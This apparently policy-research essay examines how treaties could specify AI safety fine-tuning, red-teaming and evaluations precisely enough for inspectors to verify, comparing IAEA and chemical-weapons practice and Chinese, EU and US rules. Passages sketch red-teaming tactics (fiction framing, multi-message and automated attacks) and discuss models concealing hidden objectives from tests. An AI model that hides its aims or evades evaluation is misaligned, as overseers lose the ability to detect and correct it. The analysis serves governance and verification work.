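# Specifying AI safety training and testing procedures precisely enough for international verification

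## What it means to verify a safety procedure

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what such systems can do. A few companies build these models, which major powers increasingly regard as a matter of national security. One proposal for reducing the dangers is an international agreement requiring every developer of a powerful model to train it for safety and test it in specified ways before deploying it. States that sign such an agreement will want to check whether the others are complying, which is usually called verification.

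Arms control offers decades of experience with verification, mostly of objects such as missiles and warheads. A safety procedure, by contrast, is a series of actions that a company's staff and computers carry out over weeks or months. An inspector who arrives afterwards can examine only what those actions left behind.

### How developers make and check a frontier model

The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, computer code and often images, and trains a neural network to predict each next piece of it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them slightly after each wrong prediction. Pre-training takes months on thousands of specialised chips. The finished network can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of answering questions, and it may continue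 instructions for making a nerve agent just as it would continue a recipe for bread.

Later training turns this network into something people can use. Developers give it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, and set it mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that trains an already capable model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. A developer might pair several thousand dangerous requests with refusals, and pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. As a computation, safety fine-tuning looks like any other fine-tuning, so someone who could see only how hard the chips were working could not tell which kind was under way.

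Developers then look for problems through red-teaming and evaluation. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. The safeguards are the model's own refusals and any separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Testers may disguise a forbidden request as fiction, spread it over several messages, or run software that tries thousands of phrasings. In an evaluation, the developer runs a fixed set of tests under stated conditions and scores the model, for instance on how well it can plan a cyberattack. The developer then releases the model, either as a service on the company's own computers or as downloadable weights, which anyone with the skill can retrain.

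In practice, training and testing alternate. When red-teamers find a weakness, the developer retrains the model to remove it and should then repeat the evaluations. A test result applies only to the version of the weights that was tested, so if the company keeps training after the test, the result does not cover the model it releases.

### Verification between states that do not trust each other

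The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder standard, the ability to detect non-compliance by an opponent who is trying to hide it. Ideally, detection is very likely and comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Rivals need the harder standard because a state that complies while its competitor secretly does not may end up worse off than with no agreement.

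In this literature, the prover is the state or company that tries to show its compliance, and the verifier is the foreign state, international body or agreed third party that decides whether a requirement was met. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes what a verifier can do alone from what it can do only with the prover's help. Satellites and spies can reveal a data centre without anyone's permission, but they cannot reliably show what its chips are computing. Verifying safety training and testing therefore depends almost entirely on the prover's cooperation.

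Cooperative checking has worked before with secretive parties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the site. The paper notes that there is no comparable physical measurement for harmful AI behaviour that has not yet appeared.

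Secrecy is also a harder problem here than it was with the missiles. A model's weights are files, and an inspector who copied them would have the product itself. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, partly addresses this. Both sides approve a program in advance, one supplies the encrypted model and the other supplies encrypted test questions, and only the program's result is released. The Board cautions that this protection would probably not hold against every state-level attacker.

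### Correct declarations and complete ones

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports what it has and what it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into checking whether the declared activities are compliant and checking whether there are undeclared ones.

Suppose a developer declares one model, with 40,000 examples of safety fine-tuning and 500 hours of red-teaming. The declaration may be false because the developer used only 20,000 examples, or it may be true but reveal a violation because the agreement requires 60,000. An inspector can check correctness, which covers both possibilities, by studying the model and its records. Checking completeness means looking for anything the developer left out, such as a second model trained in the same data centre, or a data centre that nobody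 else knows of. Studying the declared model will not reveal either. Baker and colleagues add that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to catch.

An agreement on safety procedures can be easier to verify because the claim that a particular model went through a procedure is a positive claim. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who needs to confirm only positive claims about the use of chips can skip or simplify some of the checks. This advantage shrinks if the agreement covers every powerful model, because the verifier must then also establish that the list of models is complete.

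The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are also limited by scale, because they apply to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. According to the paper, they could support a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, since a developer could break the second rule with a small amount of computation. The remaining 10% is easily large enough to hold a whole course of safety fine-tuning, or later training that undoes it. Accounting for chips can therefore help to show that no large model is missing from the list, but it does not establish whether each listed model received the training that the agreement requires.

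### Requirements on steps and requirements on results

A procedural requirement specifies the steps a developer must carry out. For example, testers from outside the company might have to spend at least 500 hours attacking the model's safeguards before release. An outcome requirement sets a measured result that the finished model must achieve, whatever steps the developer took. For example, the model might be allowed to comply with no more than 1% of the dangerous requests on an agreed list. These figures are illustrative.

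An agreement can require both steps and results. In one case that Baker and colleagues imagine, the required step is for developers to run specific tests of how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests indicate an unmanageable risk, the required result is a lower risk, which the developer must demonstrate with further tests before large-scale deployment.

The most important outcome to verify is alignment, meaning that the model pursues the aims its developers intended, but nobody can yet measure this directly. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same test record as a model with no hidden objective, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. Outcome requirements would otherwise seem better than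 procedural ones, because the danger lies in what the model does, and a developer who can reach the same result at lower cost should be free to do so.

Seth and Sankarapu scored 21 laws and policy documents partly on their own judgement, but the argument about identical records in their position paper does not depend on those scores. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or to put bounds on bias and robustness, but argue that such tests cannot establish the absence of deception or hidden aims.

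Looking inside the model may eventually help verifiers. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the experimenters had access to the weights and internal activity, and current rules do not give outside verifiers that access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also judges that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party.

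Steps are easier to verify because they leave records. Safety fine-tuning leaves a set of examples, a log of the training run, and copies of the weights saved before and after. Red-teaming leaves transcripts, invoices, and people whom an inspector can interview. The Board says that verifiers could check compliance with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols now or in the near future, along with the amount and location of computing power. The means it lists are human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware attestation, and whistleblower protection.

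Negotiators give up a lot in exchange, because a verified procedure proves only that the steps took place, and a developer can perform every one of them on a model that remains dangerous. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfectly verified rule needs a separate analysis of whether it serves its purpose. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for safety claims that go further than the evidence can support, and a treaty that treated records as proof of safety would make such a claim. Verified procedures can, however, assure each signatory that its rivals have not saved time and money by skipping the agreed work. That assurance may be most of what states need if they hold back mainly out of fear of being undercut.

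### What published proposals would verify

Most proposals sensibly concentrate on chips and computation, because frontier training requires computing power, which takes up space, uses electricity and can be counted by an inspector. According to the Board, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, including satellite images, customs data and chips that report their own location. Only one of the ten, inspecting AI developers through interviews, documents, training transcripts and possibly code, would help a verifier learn much about a safety procedure.

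*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures into 34 categories, from tamper-proof cameras to export controls. None of the categories is specific to safety training or red-teaming, partly because the paper covers only agreements that rely on control of hardware. It still offers a useful division of an agreement into three components: the rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms for checking compliance, which are the paper's subject.

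Draft agreements show a similar emphasis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training and verify the limit by tracking chips. Because it aims to halt dangerous development, it has less need for rules on how to develop safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes beyond hardware and would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a threshold of computation. The audits would fall under a network of government AI safety institutes with authority to pause development, and the auditors would need a standard to judge against.

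In its *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists certifying evaluations as one of three goals. It suggests checking that the tested weights match the deployed ones, so that a developer cannot submit a weaker model for testing. MIRI also warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

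The UN Board comes closest to the present subject when it lists "the application of specified safety testing and mitigations" among the claims that verification might cover. It does not say who would specify these measures, or in what terms. Baker and colleagues call the precise specification of effective rules a critical open challenge and place it outside their scope.

Diplomacy moved towards mandatory testing during 2026. In September Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. By October Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, put the number of countries above 30. Komaitis writes that the signatories want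 mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and would explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The common standards have therefore not yet been set. In November governments and companies met in connection with the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reported that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents.

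The United States and China have also begun talks, agreeing in September to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Later in September, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Domestic texts, including a Chinese standard, the European Union's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, already contain safety commitments.

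Researchers have also begun to study verification beyond chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify limits on research, though it takes no position on which research a treaty should restrict. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on development and deployment can take a form that others can verify and independently audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, addresses the problem of wording most directly. It examines how the aims of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims".

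Suppose the United States and China agreed that every powerful model must receive safety training and thorough testing before release. For inspectors to verify compliance, the agreement would have to specify which models it covers, how much training is enough, which tests count and under what conditions, and which documents would settle a dispute with a company.

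## The parts of a requirement that inspectors can check

Suppose the American and Chinese negotiators write into a treaty that "developers shall conduct adequate red-teaming". Two inspectors visit the same company and read the same transcripts, in which four testers attack a model over ten working days. One inspector, who used to test security at a bank, considers ten days more than enough. The other, a microbiologist, judges the testing inadequate because none of the testers knew any biology. Both can defend their verdicts because the treaty does not define "adequate".

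A clause is checkable if two competent inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. It is judgment-based if inspectors must interpret its key word case by case. Negotiators could test a draft before signing it by giving several inspectors the same mock records, having them work separately, and counting how often they disagree. A checkable clause can still be of little use, since a rule requiring one hour of red-teaming would be easy to check but achieve almost nothing.

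### Seven elements

A procedural requirement must specify seven things for inspectors to be able to check it. The trigger determines which models are covered and when the duty arises. The action is what the developer must do, and the quantity is how much of it. The conditions are the circumstances of the work, such as who does it and with what access to the model. The last three are the evidence the developer must keep, the method the verifier uses to check it, and the rule for deciding from the findings whether the developer complied. A requirement for "adequate red-teaming" specifies only the action.

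Without a trigger, a company can argue that its model is not powerful enough to be covered, or test an early version and release a later one. If the text does not define the action, the company can choose the cheapest version of it. Red-teaming, for example, may mean a chemist spending a week trying to get a synthesis route from the model, or a script that sends the same thousand prompts to every new release.

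A requirement for a quantity of testing needs to define the unit as well as the number. If it calls for 500 hours of attacks on a model, it needs to specify whether only human hours count, because software running in a hundred parallel copies accumulates 500 hours in an afternoon. Even 500 hours of skilled human work can be useless under the wrong conditions, for instance if the company allows each tester only twenty messages a day.

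Before the work begins, developers must know what evidence to keep, because nobody can reconstruct a missing log afterwards. If the agreement does not specify the evidence, an honest company and a dishonest one may both offer only a short report stating that red-teaming took place.

Records are of little use if nobody has the right to examine them. In their case studies of security agreements, Wasil and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons anyway, and the world learned of it from defectors. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method for the Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information. AI companies would raise the same objection. By contrast, the longest of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three annexes covers inspection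 procedures, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for that treaty.

The decision rule is easy to forget. If an inspector finds records for 470 hours of red-teaming where the agreement requires 500, the developer might call the shortfall trivial and a rival government might call it a breach. Without a decision rule, the agreement gives no way to settle the dispute. The rule must also cover a developer who refuses to show anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define such a refusal as a procedural violation, so that the verifier doesn't have to prove what the developer was hiding.

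The table rewrites the vague sentence element by element, with illustrative figures.

| Element | Rewritten wording | Judgment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before the first release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and again before releasing a version with changed weights | Little, once the text defines "release" |
| Action | Testers try to make the model answer the dangerous requests on an agreed list | Whether the testers made a serious attempt |
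| Quantity | 500 hours of work by people, excluding automated attacks | None |
| Conditions | Outside testers, including two qualified biologists, attack the release version with no limit on messages | Whether the testers are independent and competent |
| Evidence | Full transcripts, time sheets, and a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, kept for five years | None, once the parties fix the format |
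| Method of checking | Inspectors choose transcripts at random, compare the fingerprint with the released model, and interview testers | How much weight to give an interview |
| Decision rule | Non-compliant if the records show under 500 hours, if the fingerprints differ, or if the developer withholds a chosen transcript | None for these three findings; some if an interview contradicts the records |

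The rewriting narrows the original disagreement but doesn't remove it. The banker and the microbiologist may still disagree about whether the testers tried hard, which a time sheet can't show. But they will agree on how many hours the testers worked, which weights they attacked, and whether two of the testers had degrees in biology.

### Why vague wording costs more between states

National laws often use words like "adequate", which work tolerably well there but less well in treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains why. It describes international law along three dimensions. Obligation is whether a commitment legally binds the state, precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the required conduct, and delegation is how far states let third parties interpret and apply the rule.

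Their scale of precision starts with determinate rules, which leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Rules that leave broad discretion are lower, followed by standards that have a meaning only in a specific situation. The lowest level is wording under which nobody can determine whether conduct complies. "Adequate red-teaming" is on the second-lowest level, with the standards. The rewritten version is near the top in how precisely it specifies quantity and evidence, and around the middle in how precisely it specifies the seriousness of the attempt.

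A vague national law can become precise as courts apply it. The American Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have built up precedent about what that covers. International courts and agencies are fewer and weaker, so the states bound by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves, as Abbott and colleagues observe. Under the original sentence, the American and Chinese governments would each decide whether their own companies had done enough red-teaming.

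The US–Soviet arms control treaties combined high obligation and high precision with little delegation. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to do the same, because it is hard to imagine either government letting an international court rule on its leading AI companies. States can even use precision to avoid delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a precise text may indicate that states have handed over little authority. In the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court's charter, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to leave the court less to decide.

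Abbott and colleagues also warn that vague wording is generally deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree on 500 hours of red-teaming may settle for "adequate" because each can interpret it in their own way at home. A precise rule is also not always stricter. In their example, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 40, so a speed limit of 55 would slow them down less than the vague instruction. A company that already does 2,000 hours of red-teaming would not be constrained by a 500-hour rule, and might take it as permission to cut back.

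### Who works out the content, and when

Legal scholars call a command such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" a rule, and one such as "do not drive recklessly" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between them by cost. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator decides what a standard requires after someone has acted. Rules therefore cost more to create, while standards cost more for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging their conduct.

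Before writing "500 hours" of testing into an agreement, governments would have to pay for research into how many serious weaknesses testers find in the first hundred hours and how many in the fifth hundred. Writing "adequate" instead would save that money, but every developer would then have to guess what inspectors will accept, and every inspection would reopen the question. The usual economic case for a precise rule is that many people benefit from one decision, as millions of drivers do from a speed limit. That case is weaker here because only a few companies build frontier models and their methods change quickly. The balance still favors a precise rule because a dispute between nuclear powers is far more serious than one between a driver and a magistrate, and an argument over the word "adequate" could end the agreement.

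Kaplow also notes that rules that are easy to consult are more likely to shape behaviour, since people can find out what the law requires before they act. But rules can cover too much or too little. Five hundred hours may be excessive for a model that only predicts the weather, and far too few for one that operates laboratory equipment. Drafters can reduce this problem by making the rule more detailed, with different hours for different kinds of model. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set, so even a long schedule of hours would still be a rule, because the parties would have fixed it in advance.

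### Regulating plans, actions or results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and identify a type of regulation for each stage. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Technology-based (or design-based) regulation prescribes the equipment or steps the firm must use when it acts. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the means to the firm. An outcome requirement is performance-based, but a procedural requirement can be either management-based or technology-based. The clause in the table is technology-based because it prescribes steps, even though it prescribes no machinery.

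The best type depends on two facts about the industry. If a regulator can easily measure the harmful output, performance rules are attractive. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can find steps that suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for management-based regulation when outputs are hard to measure and firms vary. Frontier AI seems to fit this description, since tests cannot yet rule out hidden aims and training methods differ between developers and between models.

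American food regulation illustrates the approach. Inspectors used to poke and sniff carcasses, which does not detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to identify every point in their process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it, and record what they did when a reading fell outside the limit. The firms choose the limits themselves. An inspector can readily confirm that a limit exists and that the records show the plant staying within it, but whether the limit is sensible is a matter of opinion. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge the ambiguity over what counts as good management.

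That ambiguity is a bigger problem in a treaty. If a developer's own plan calls for 50 hours of red-teaming and its records show 50 hours, the inspector must report compliance, and a foreign government will ask why its rival's company was allowed to choose the number. A law can also require firms to write plans without requiring them to follow those plans. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, requires companies to plan how they will use fewer toxic chemicals, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but companies do not have to carry it out.

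Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. A firm plans if the cost of planning, minus what it expects to gain from the plan, is less than P₁, the expected penalty for not planning. Once it has a plan, it learns the payoff M from carrying it out, which may be negative, and goes ahead if M is greater than −P₂, where P₂ is the expected penalty for not carrying out the plan. Suppose carrying out a red-teaming plan would cost a developer $5 million, and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching a failure to carry it out, which carries a $20 million fine. The expected penalty is only $2 million, so a developer who cares only about money will not carry out the plan.

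The parts of a requirement can be specified in different ways. Every developer can keep transcripts and fingerprint its weights, whatever its training methods, so an agreement can dictate those steps. The choice of which dangers to investigate beyond an agreed minimum depends on the AI model, so it is better set out in a plan.

### What nuclear inspectors conclude from a number

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It bases this work on the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is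 not.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency uses these estimates to determine how often inspectors should visit. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials once irradiated, and a year for low-enriched uranium. That edition also defined a "high" probability of detection as 90% and a "low" one as 20%.

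From these figures the inspectors can work out how many items to examine. If a store holds N items, a thief would have to empty at least D of them to obtain a significant quantity, and the agency accepts a probability β of missing the theft, the required sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

For example, if a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief must empty four to get 8 kilograms. For a 90% chance of detecting the theft, β is 0.1 and the inspectors must measure 44 containers. For a 20% chance, they need to measure only six.

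If the inspectors find nothing missing, they can conclude only that nobody diverted a significant quantity from this store during the accounting period, and they know how likely their sampling was to catch such a diversion. They also limit false accusations by choosing in advance how often their statistics may indicate a loss when nothing is missing. In the 2001 edition, this false-alarm rate was usually 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example.

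The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming records. Suppose a developer presents 10,000 transcripts, and the parties have agreed that 500 fabricated ones would be a serious violation. A random sample of 46 has a 90% chance of including at least one fake. But the IAEA formula applies only if inspectors recognise a defective item when they measure it. If they can spot only half of the fakes, the chance of detection falls to about 69%. They may spot fewer than half, since a language model can easily write convincing transcripts.

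A more basic difference is that the 8-kilogram figure comes from weapons physics. No comparable finding links a number of red-teaming hours to a catastrophe, so negotiators would have to agree on a number largely by convention. Inspectors could then conclude only that the developer did the agreed amount of work.

Even the IAEA, which can show by sampling that a state's declaration is correct, must use judgment to decide whether the declaration is complete. Its most ambitious finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency evaluates everything it knows about the state, including open sources and information from third parties, and decides whether anything gives cause for concern.

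### Lists and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons posed a different drafting problem, since many poisons have ordinary uses and chemists can always invent new ones. The treaty addresses this with two kinds of text. One is a set of three lists, called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), places chemicals in these schedules based on factors such as toxicity, history as a weapon and commercial importance. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities.

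The other kind of text is a definition based on purpose, which specialists call the general-purpose criterion. Article II, in the treaty text on the OPCW website, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. This exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The schedules identify chemicals for verification, and the annex states that they do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule because waterworks and factories use so much of it, but a state that fills shells with chlorine is making chemical weapons.

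With a schedule, an inspector can identify a substance, measure it, and check whether the plant's declaration is right. The general-purpose criterion requires the inspector to judge intention. Quantities and equipment provide some evidence, as when a waterworks has ten years' supply of chlorine and a workshop for artillery shells, but two competent inspectors could still disagree about a less obvious case.

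The Convention uses the two texts at different times. Routine verification follows the schedules, although NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* notes that it also covers plants making certain unlisted organic chemicals. A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues report that these inspections can begin within 12 hours of notice.

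An AI agreement could pair its texts in the same way. A technical annex would list the required tests and hours of red-teaming, and the main text would forbid releasing a model that the developer has good reason to think would help someone cause a catastrophe. Inspectors would routinely check compliance with the annex, and could certify that a company had met all of its requirements. If the company had also found a danger the annex didn't mention and released the model anyway, the general prohibition would give other states grounds to object. Those states would then need the developer's internal messages and risk assessments, which inspectors would have no reason to request when checking compliance with the annex.

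## What Chinese, European and American texts already require

Governments have already written rules on safety training and testing for companies in their own markets, and treaty negotiators would probably start from those. Five texts come closest to a usable starting point: a Chinese national standard, the European Union's Code of Practice, an accord between the White House and six companies, a secret American testing framework, and a Californian law. Their drafters did not have foreign inspectors in mind, but judging the texts by what an inspector would need shows how much of a technical annex already exists.

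### China's numbered tests

GB/T 45654-2025 is a Chinese national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Two state agencies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, so some of the companies a treaty would cover already have experience writing rules in this style.

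For each requirement, an appendix gives an evaluation method, an expected result and a judgment rule. The method tells the assessor which documents to read, how many items to sample and what to look for. The judgment rule hardly varies. The provider complies if the assessor obtains every expected result, apart from a few optional ones, and otherwise does not comply. The main numbers are these:

| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
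|---|---|---|
| Answers to general safety questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to general safety questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
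| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The general questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 listed risks. The two kinds of refusal question come from separate banks of at least 500 each. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

A provider fails if people find only 899 acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Assessors have no discretion to pass it, but they could still disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable. For example, one of the 31 risks includes "harming the national image", and a Chinese and an American assessor might well grade an answer criticising Beijing's economic policy differently. The standard calls for written criteria for recognising each risk but does not supply them.

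The text does not supply the test questions. It requires at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions in the bank. A provider that writes its own bank can fill the remaining 870 places with questions its model already handles well. The 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a model could fail every one of 50 questions on promoting terrorism and still pass.

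The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's own output, before any other software has processed it. This condition is right for a treaty because it prevents a provider from passing by putting a filter in front of a badly trained model. The appendix tests how a model answers fairly direct questions, and doesn't require testers to disguise a question or keep trying after a refusal. This is much easier to standardise than red-teaming, but less informative about what a determined attacker could do.

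The standard contains many numbers, but it sets no minimum amount of safety training. It requires providers to treat the safety of the model's output as a main indicator of quality during training, and mentions safety fine-tuning only as an example of a measure they may adopt. The assessor checks that the provider has technical measures for improving safety, and that the training records show it applied them and tested the results. A provider that fine-tuned its model on 50 examples could therefore get the same verdict as one that used 50,000.

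The rules for preparing those examples are much stricter. Every item of safety data must have approval from at least one reviewer who did not label it, and the assessor checks the task logs for a record of each approval. A Chinese provider that follows the standard will therefore already have records that an inspector could use to count its safety examples. Adding a minimum number would be a small change to the text, but no one knows what the number should be.

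The standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in its name indicates, and its appendix of evaluation methods is "for reference". Anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet the 90% mark, which is in the main text. The sample sizes, the 95% and 5% limits on refusals and the 96% mark for training data are only in the appendix. In practice the standard probably carries more weight than its recommended status implies, because it supports the filing and registration of services that could influence public opinion. In its introduction, however, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

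A treaty on catastrophic risks would need a different list of risks. The Chinese list covers subversion, separatism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks by a model or loss of human control, though its catch-all for other illegal content could cover instructions for making a weapon. Some clauses also require judgment, despite the standard's format. For instance, the assessor must decide whether the provider has mixed domestic and foreign training data in "a reasonable proportion".

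### Europe's "state of the art"

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they have done so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers these risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European list is therefore much closer than the Chinese one to what a treaty would need.

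The chapter is fairly precise about when duties arise. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold might catch hundreds of models within a few years. A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. It must also confirm its written safety framework at least two weeks before that date, and an inspector could check this by comparing the two dates. During development, it runs lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" that it defines itself.

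Appendix 3 governs the tests in the full assessment and is much less precise. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during a test. These methods should draw out at least as much as a realistic misuser could. Testers need suitable expertise and adequate access to the model, computing power and time. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one already assessed or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

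The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for an evaluation. Because this is only an example, a developer that allows 12 days for testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is not automatically in breach. The developer could say that its evaluators reused software from the previous model and finished early. An inspector would then have to judge whether 12 days were enough for this model.

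Earlier drafts of the Code attached key performance indicators to the commitments, which would have made compliance easier to check by giving the regulator something to count. The drafters dropped the indicators before the final version.

They had good reasons to prefer general wording. Elicitation techniques improve quickly, and a developer that exactly followed a detailed specification from July 2025 would be testing its late-2026 models with outdated methods. The meaning of "state of the art" can change without anyone amending the text. The chapter also allows less demanding methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a risk, so a company does not have to spend a month testing for a danger that its model clearly cannot pose.

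General wording works best when someone has the authority to interpret it. In Europe that is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. As of late 2026, the Commission can therefore fine a company whose view of the state of the art it rejects, whether or not the company signed the Code.

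An agreement between the United States and China is unlikely to have either the regulator or the court. It would also need people who can make these judgments. The chairs of the European drafting group wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit alone, and 200 to implement the whole Act. An international inspectorate working from the same text would need similar expertise, and its staff would come from countries that disagree about which companies to trust.

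### An accord and a state law in the United States

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports.

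The accord gives more detail about who should check than about what they should check. The external auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company itself decides how the controls are intended to operate, so this is management-based regulation without legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing them.

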